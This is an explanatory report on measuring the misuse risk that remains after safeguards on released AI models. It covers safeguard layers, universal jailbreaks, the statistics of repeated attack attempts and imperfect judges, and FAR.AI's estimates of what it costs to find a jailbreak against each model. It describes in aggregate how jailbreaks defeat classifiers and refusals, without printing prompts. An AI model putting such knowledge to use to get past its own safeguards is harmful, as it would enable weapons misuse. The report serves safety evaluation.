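# Quantifying the misuse risk that remains after safeguards on released AI models

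## What residual misuse risk means and what it is made of

Residual misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI model to do serious harm despite its developer's safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, need safeguards because much of what makes them useful to a vaccine researcher or a network administrator would also make them useful to an attacker. Developers worry most about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Safeguards against these attacks sometimes fail, so some risk remains after every release of a capable model, and developers, governments and outside researchers have been trying to estimate how much.

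Engineers in other fields have long had to manage residual risk. In safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers document what they did about each risk they could not eliminate through design, and a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For an AI model, the risk owner is usually the company that wants to sell it.

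Misuse requires a person who intends harm. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) separates a model's vulnerability to such people and its dual-use capabilities, such as skill at hacking, from the model's own "concerning propensities", such as a tendency to deceive the user. Residual misuse risk does not include what a model might do unprompted, which is a different problem with different evidence.

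### The same model with and without safeguards

The pre-mitigation model is the model without its safeguards, and the post-mitigation model is the same model with them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, take the pre-mitigation model to be a version that its developer has trained to answer every request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls such a version "helpful-only". Anthropic used one for much of its biological testing because a model that keeps refusing looks less capable than it is. This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions, but testers can only approximate a model with no safeguards.

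Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases release decisions on the same comparison. Google first assesses inherent risk, which is the harm the model could contribute to without safeguards, and then residual risk, which is what remains with safeguards in place. Google may still release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability to the public if the company judges the residual risk acceptable.

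The same model can be released with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strict safeguards and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones. An estimate of residual risk therefore has to specify the safeguards and the users as well as the model.

### The layers

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This safeguard is weak on its own. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that many widely known jailbreaks (prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards) defeat the refusals of most models that have no further protection.

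The further protection is mainly classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that screen the traffic. An input classifier checks the request, an output classifier checks the answer, and either can block the exchange. The developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier acts. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The biology safeguards were similarly cautious. Two months after launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Each such adjustment creates a new post-mitigation model, and someone has to measure its misses again.

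Account controls act on the person instead of the request. In the hypothetical deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests is suspended, then warned, then banned. Identity checks make it hard to come back under a new name, and a human reviewer can report the worst cases to the authorities. These controls make looking for a jailbreak slower and riskier, though jailbreaks remain possible.

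Finally, vetted access loosens the safeguards for people with a legitimate need. As of February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological classifiers, had exempted a few hundred other users, and ran a separate service for US officials with security clearances. The classifiers provide no protection against misuse of these accounts, so preventing it depends on vetting the users and keeping outsiders from stealing their credentials.

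Developers stack these layers hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests. The pair misses 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if both miss the same requests. Attackers look for tricks that fool both layers. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accordingly describes efforts to estimate residual risk that consider the controls both individually and together.

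A safeguard layer also has to be switched on to reduce risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Even a thorough test of the classifiers would have provided no information about those conversations.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

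Developers test the layers with a red team, a group of people they pay or invite to attack the system. Its findings can range from trivial to very serious. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

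There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Clymer and colleagues set a very high one. They require a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is as good as unrestricted access would give. In its February report, Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree and also considers how much of its ability the model keeps when jailbroken. Many of the jailbreaks the company had seen appeared, in limited testing, to make the answers worse, sometimes much worse. An attacker may gain little from a universal jailbreak that produces confused answers. A count of universal jailbreaks therefore means little unless the study states its threshold.

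### From intent to harm

Between a person's intention and a catastrophe lie several steps. Somebody has to try. That person has to get past the safeguards. The answers have to help. The attempt has to succeed in the physical world or on a real network, and the success has to do damage. In its simplest form the arithmetic looks like this:

added harm per year = N × s × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here N is the number of serious attempts in a year, s is the share of them in which the person gets past the safeguards, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, p₁ is the chance that it succeeds with the model's full help, and D is the average damage from a success. We subtract p₀ because some attempts would succeed without the model.

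In an invented example, there are 50 attempts a year, the model's help raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and each success kills 1,000 people. Without the model, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. The pre-mitigation model (s = 1) adds 200. If safeguards stop nine in ten attempts from getting help, the post-mitigation model adds 20. The residual risk is these 20 expected deaths a year above the toll without the model.

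The formula simplifies a lot. It treats getting past the safeguards as yes or no, whereas Clymer and colleagues' fuller model includes the time safeguards take up for the attacker. It holds N fixed, though more people might try if the model is capable. It also multiplies averages, as if the people who get past the safeguards were typical of those who try. They are probably more skilled than most, which makes them more likely to succeed and also less in need of help. Still, the formula shows which factor each kind of evidence helps estimate.

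Evidence about N comes mostly from people who were caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. These cases show that people do try to misuse models, but it is much harder to say how many tried without being noticed.

Two common measures belong to s: the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer under a stated set of requests, attacks and judge, and a safeguard's failure rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that it lets through. But both are usually measured per request, while s concerns people and their projects. Suppose that the safeguards fail on 1% of requests, each time independently. Someone who needs a single answer and can ask a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting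 it, while someone who needs thirty answers, each on the first try, has a chance of one in 10⁶⁰. The second figure no longer holds if there is a universal jailbreak, because the failures are then not independent: a jailbreak that works on one request works on nearly all of them. Developers therefore fear universal jailbreaks more than isolated failures.

Which of the two people better represents the risk depends on the weapon. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but says it cannot be confident about this. If one long session were enough to produce a usable plan, its safeguards would offer less protection than it claims for the slower scenario. Cyber attacks can move much faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which a Mythos model wrote a working exploit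 for an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes. A safeguard that relies on noticing a pattern over several weeks would offer little protection against such an attack.

Jailbreaks are also only one way to get around safeguards. Anthropic lists others, including abusing a trusted user's exemption, stealing the model's weights and piecing together help from questions that look benign. An attack success rate, even a perfect one, covers only the routes the testers tried.

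Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them. In the formula, it is the gap between p₀ and p₁. Researchers seldom measure this gap directly because they can't run trials in which volunteers make real weapons. Instead, they measure proxies such as the quality of a written plan. For the Anthropic system card, experts rated uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time.

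A model can help someone plan an attack without enabling them to carry it out. In another exercise for the same card, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. The model contributed substantially to the design, but reviewers found the resulting plans only marginally feasible. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. This is somewhat reassuring about misuse by novices, but less so about misuse by people with real training.

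D is an average over very unequal outcomes, so it depends almost entirely on how likely the worst of them is. Anthropic notes that past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and have caused limited casualties. A pathogen able to start a pandemic, however, could kill millions. Faster software patching or better medical preparation also lowers D without any change to the model.

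### Why a jailbreak is not yet a risk

If any factor in the product is close to zero, the others hardly matter. For example, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until the controls were lifted at the end of the month. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The jailbreak was real, but by Anthropic's account p₁ − p₀ was close to zero. Anthropic had a commercial stake in that conclusion, although it also reports that government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

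Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, then proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can find them. This clearly improves on counting jailbreaks, but it leaves out how many people would use one and what damage they would do, so a severity score is only one input to a risk estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing step as deciding which safeguard measurements, at which thresholds, correspond to a given level of risk.

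Much also depends on what p₀ stands for. If "the other tools available" include rival AI models, a developer can argue that its own release adds little risk because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Google allows for this reasoning by considering, among other factors, whether a comparable public model already has weaker safeguards. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every developer applies it, the total risk grows while each release looks harmless. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly between companies, so an attacker whom one model stops could try another. Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, on top of what other developers' models already pose, from "absolute" risk, which would exist if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. Anyone publishing a figure should specify which of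 the two it describes.

### When the weights are public

Everything so far assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and users access it remotely. Some developers instead publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it. The developer's classifiers and account bans then no longer apply to downloaded copies, and users can train the refusals away. Google accepts that releasing weights may allow the removal of any safeguard built into a model or deployed with it. In the formula, s goes to 1 for anyone who can remove the safeguards or who downloads a copy from which someone else has removed them, and a later patch cannot lower it.

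Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Anthropic removed some of Claude Opus 4.6's training data for this purpose, but thought it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo the effect by further training. The safety argument for open models therefore has to rest mostly on what the model can do, who would misuse it, and how well society could absorb an attack.

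### Why the question became pressing

While models were too weak to help much with a weapon, p₁ was close to p₀ and leaky safeguards mattered little. That argument began to weaken in 2025, when Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. Other companies have policies for the same situation. OpenAI's "High" threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes safeguards a condition for releasing a model that would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario.

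By 2026, models on general sale were in this position. According to Axios, Anthropic said when it first previewed its Mythos-class models that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. In June it released one to the public as Fable 5, and in September it released a successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic treats the model underlying Fable 5.1 as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the model anyway because it believes that classifiers, access controls and other protections keep the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". In February, it had called the risk from its earlier models "very low but not negligible".

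## The statistics of rare and unseen failures

The safeguard failures that could lead to a catastrophe are rare, and small tests can miss them. A developer may try a few thousand attacks before release, while the most popular models answer billions of requests a day. A few formulas, several of them from medicine, use test results to estimate how often failures will occur after release, but each relies on assumptions that attackers have good reason to violate.

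### Repeated tries

Suppose that one attempt gets past a safeguard with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 5,000 has a 99% chance.

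An attack success rate therefore means little unless we know how many tries each request got. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and another scored 31% with one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, at a setting that makes its answers more random. After 50 tries each, 83% of the requests had succeeded at least once. The best dedicated jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

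Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can help either the developer or the attacker. A classifier that recognises a topic will probably block the thousandth copy of a request for the same reason it blocked the first, and the developer may ban the account well before then. But an attacker learns from refusals, so later attempts may be better. The formula assumes an attacker who does not learn from failures, is not penalised for them, and has the same independent chance of success on every attempt.

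### When a test finds nothing

Tests of strong safeguards often find no failures at all. This does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. To find the limit, we look for the rate p at which a clean result in n independent attempts would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies have to use the rule when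 a side effect has not appeared in their trials.

The rule also applies to hours of testing. Suppose that a red team attacks a system for 3,000 hours, roughly the scale of one Anthropic programme, and never breaks it. The true rate could still be 3/3,000, or one break per 1,000 hours. If real attackers then spend 100,000 hours on the system, the test result is compatible with about 100 breaks or with none.

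Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on none of them could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174. Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given true failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
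|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Testing 520 prompts without a failure is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. The largest benchmark Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

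How much testing is enough depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur considers a regulator who judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator needs 915 test prompts without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.005% from 0.01%. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds in favour of the safer model. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Makers of aviation software face the same limit.

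The upper bound is easy to misread as an estimate. If one developer runs 300 attacks and another runs 3,000, and neither finds a failure, their upper bounds are 1% and 0.1%. Anyone who puts these numbers into a risk model as failure rates will conclude that the first system is ten times as dangerous, when the only known difference is the size of the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in this kind of later calculation. It recommends starting from what is already known about the event and including the whole range of uncertainty in later calculations. For safeguards, that prior knowledge might include how well similar systems resisted attack, but developers and critics will disagree about what to assume.

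### Judges that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that testers know which attacks succeeded. In large tests, the judge is usually another AI model, and it makes two kinds of error. It flags some harmless answers as harmful (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). The observed success rate is therefore a mixture:

observed = true × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true) × false positive rate

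Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its automated judge has a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. If this judge marks 50% of attacks as successful, the corrected figure is (0.50 − 0.023) / 0.741, or about 64%. If it marks 1% as successful, the formula gives a negative number, because false positives alone would produce about 2.3% even if every attack failed. A result of 1% therefore cannot be distinguished from zero.

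The error rates are estimates too. The 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so an observed success rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate between about 0.8% and 5.2%, before we allow for uncertainty about the false negatives. This uncertainty matters much more when attacks rarely succeed than when they often do.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge is weak. If the judge has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 60%, the denominator is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

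When the observed rate is zero and the judge never raises a false alarm, the formula returns zero no matter how many failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in an AI agent that handled transactions. It concluded that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the answers. If they have, evaluators can adjust the rule of three by dividing its bound by the share of failures the judge catches. For 3,000 attacks with no detected failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.13% with the *AI Security Leaderboard* judge, and to 0.5% with a judge that catches one failure in five.

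Judges can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. In practice, two judges often misclassified as harmful a kind of safe answer typical of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but seldom made that mistake with other models. Testers therefore need to measure a judge's errors separately for each model they compare.

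### Near-duplicate attacks

Test builders often write a modest number of templates and then produce many variations on each. If a safeguard blocks one variation, it will probably block the others, so the hundredth adds less information than the first. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of variations, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample is then about 153, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.57% to about 2%. If all prompts in a family have the same outcome (ρ = 1), the effective sample is about 21 and the bound is about 13%. Correlation always weakens a clean result, but Kaur cautions that putting the effective size into the rule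 of three is only a rough approximation, and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Collecting several responses to each prompt raises the same problem. In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. But the company had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the failure rate per prompt (95% interval: 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

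How much near-duplicates matter depends on what we want to generalise to. *AI Security Leaderboard* drew 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a pool of more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the draw was random, the rule of three applies to the pool even though many of its members resemble each other, so no more than about 0.3% of the combinations should be universal. In a pool of 100 million, that could still be 300,000 jailbreaks. The pool also contains only 23 core strategies. Even if these were a random sample of all the strategies people might think of, 23 failures would be consistent with up to about 12% of strategies succeeding.

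Near-duplicates can also make a weak model look worse than it is. Ten jailbreaks that share one trick exploit a single weakness, which one fix may remove. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore discounts successful jailbreaks according to how many techniques they share.

### What averages hide

The same average success rate can imply very different risks when attackers can retry. Suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time on average and that an attacker tries each request 100 times. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once. If a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the rest have none, about 10% will succeed at least once. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, 1% will succeed, no matter how many times the attacker tries.

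Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Each request followed the repeated-try formula, but the average success rate across all requests approached 100% much more slowly because a small group of requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which was jailbroken on every request within the number of tries allowed.

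This makes it hard to predict from a short test what a persistent attacker will achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried each of 159 requests 100 times and predicted how many would succeed within 1,000 tries. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the repeated-try formula, missed the true figure by 12 percentage points on average and was too low in nearly every case. This is because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets a rate of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 3%, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

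Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution to the spread of success rates across requests, which allows for requests that have not succeeded yet but will with more tries. This cut the average error to 1.7 points. In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α, where α depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. With α = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many tries reduces that share to about 40% of its earlier value. They also found that more tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a crude attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first try, but better by the fifteenth.

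A 1% success rate among people who try to bypass a model's safeguards could mean that each of them has a small chance of succeeding, or that one in a hundred reliably succeeds. In the second case, more attempts by the other 99 add no risk, and the risk depends on whether the person who succeeds means harm or shares the method.

A different kind of extrapolation predicts how a model will behave when it receives many more different requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces a harmful output, even if none has yet done so, and use only the ten highest probabilities. In a sample of 1,000 requests, the step from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% shows how quickly the probability of harmful output rises as requests become more unusual. After a suitable transformation, the points lie close to a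 straight line, which can be extended to forecast the worst request in 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Their forecasts of the chance that at least one of many requests produces the harmful output were typically off by a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test requests. This chance can be high even when each request is very unlikely to produce the harmful output. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

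A developer can use forecasts this rough to see that a failure is likely after release, which a count of zero failures cannot show, but could hardly use them to certify that a failure is unlikely. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any answer that might help an attacker. The experiments covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test set, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

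### Attackers who adapt

All of these methods assume that the attempts in a test are a random sample of the attempts that will follow. This is reasonable for surgical patients, who do not choose their complications, but attackers read about jailbreaks, notice what the model refuses, and try what the testers left out. Suppose a safeguard has one weak spot that accounts for a tiny share of the test prompts and nearly all of the real attacks. As Kaur points out, a clean test is then compatible with a real failure rate close to 100%. A larger sample of the same prompts would not help much.

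Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of those users were not attempting an attack, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

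The choice of attacks can greatly change the measured success rate, even when the techniques are the same. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, 1.8% of random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% of the combinations an experienced red-teamer chose from the same set. Both sets of attacks were fixed in advance, so the tests left out methods that adjust to the model's responses. The researchers expect those methods to work better against the strongest safeguards.

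Testers can respond by hiring people who adapt, but then each person's whole effort counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the last reply. If ten such people all fail, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as about a quarter. If the 3,000 clean hours came from 100 people who each worked for 30 hours, up to about 3% of such people could still succeed within 30 hours. The test provides no direct evidence about someone who works for 300 hours, because that person's last hour may be much more productive than the first.

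A few good trials can nevertheless provide more evidence than thousands of poor ones. Kaur imagines a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A benchmark meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. A team that breaks 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Developers could find out which kind of team they have by running it against a model they know to be weak, but Kaur notes that they almost never report doing so.

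Despite the objection about sampling, the upper bound therefore still holds, but only for attackers with similar skill, tools, time and information to those tested, working against the same version of the safeguards. If most people who would misuse a model are less capable than professional red-teamers, a bound based on the professionals probably covers them too. It does not cover a well-funded group, or anyone who thinks of a technique that no tester tried. By contrast, a single universal jailbreak that others can reproduce proves that the safeguards can fail, without any assumption about sampling.

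## Automated attack tests

Automated tests can supply the large samples that these statistics require. A program sends thousands of attacks to a model, another model judges the answers, and the testers can repeat the process on the next release. In 2026, one large automated test found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, while another got more than 600 harmful answers from it. The results are compatible because the tests used different requests, attacks and definitions of success.

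### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested four flagship models in June and July 2026: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It assembled 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half are technical requests that would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave, and the other half make the harmful intent obvious. As a check, FAR.AI sent every goal ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

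The attacks were 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Running every attack on every goal for four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each attack faced 8 goals from the domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
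2. The survivors faced 24 new goals and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 goals. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

The filter probably discarded few universal jailbreaks, because an attack with a 75% chance of succeeding on each goal would pass the first stage 97% of the time.

Random search found 63 attacks that were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's 500 attacks included 385 such attacks against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks and the red-teamer's attacks did well in nearly the same domains (rank correlation 0.93). Random search was therefore a good way to find where the safeguards were weak, but it greatly understated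 how weak they were.

Biology was the exception, with no attack universal against any of the four models, although the red-teamer's set had included ten against the older Grok 4.3. In Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, attributed this partly to developers having started with biology, since safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for use. Gleave also thinks the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry.

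Two systems can both score zero because of different layers of safeguards. Without any jailbreak, Fable 5's outer safeguards rejected all 360 goals before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards rejected most of the biological and cyber requests but less than 3% of the chemical ones, so the chemical refusals came mostly from the model itself. The test measures whether the whole system blocks attacks, which is what matters for residual risk, but not how many layers an attacker would still face after defeating the first.

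### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's best-known figures are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI divided its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated the cost of finding the first:

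cost to find one ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for a query, so an expensive model looks safer than a cheap one with equally good safeguards.

The number of candidates tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are among the attacks. FAR.AI also raises this number when the successful attacks share techniques. This correction is debatable, because if 63 of 1,000 candidates work, someone trying them in random order will need about 16 tries on average to find one that works, whether or not the 63 are similar.

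Attempts per candidate is the number of queries needed to establish that an attack is reliable. FAR.AI assumes an attacker who limits queries by first trying each candidate on 8 requests and dropping it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on 103 requests in total, which is usually enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs 20 cents, one candidate in ten survives the first 8 requests, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, and the first universal jailbreak costs about 0.20 × 50 × 17.5 = $175. The real estimates were:

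| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

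All the finite costs in the table are higher than the $58 and $278 averages for the same models. The table covers one domain at a time, while the averages count a jailbreak that is universal in any of the five domains. The table's method also requires more testing before an attack counts, gives less weight to attacks that barely meet the threshold, and corrects for shared techniques.

The choice between the two measures can reverse a conclusion. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain because the average there was only $24. But in the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. Random search probably found many cyber jailbreaks that were similar to each other or barely universal. The post also says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, but the full results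 show no universal attack in biology.

The estimates also assume an attacker who tries to save money. One who skipped the first screen and ran all 103 tests on every candidate would pay five to eleven times as much. FAR.AI varied this and other assumptions, and the ranking of the models never changed. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, which leave out labour and banned accounts and assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The amounts also don't apply to someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum, since that person pays nothing to find it.

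### Why $14,200 does not measure the strength of a safeguard

If no candidate is universal, the formula divides by zero. FAR.AI then applies the rule of three and calculates as if three successes had been expected, which is one in every 333 for a test of 1,000 candidates. The bound depends on the number of candidates, the price of an attempt and the attempts per candidate. The strength of the safeguards affects it only in that the test found no universal candidate.

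This is why Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 have the same bound for biology, even though attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded easily in the other four domains. With the same safeguards, the bound would have been about $142,000 if FAR.AI had tested 10,000 candidates without success, and about $1,420 if it had tested 100.

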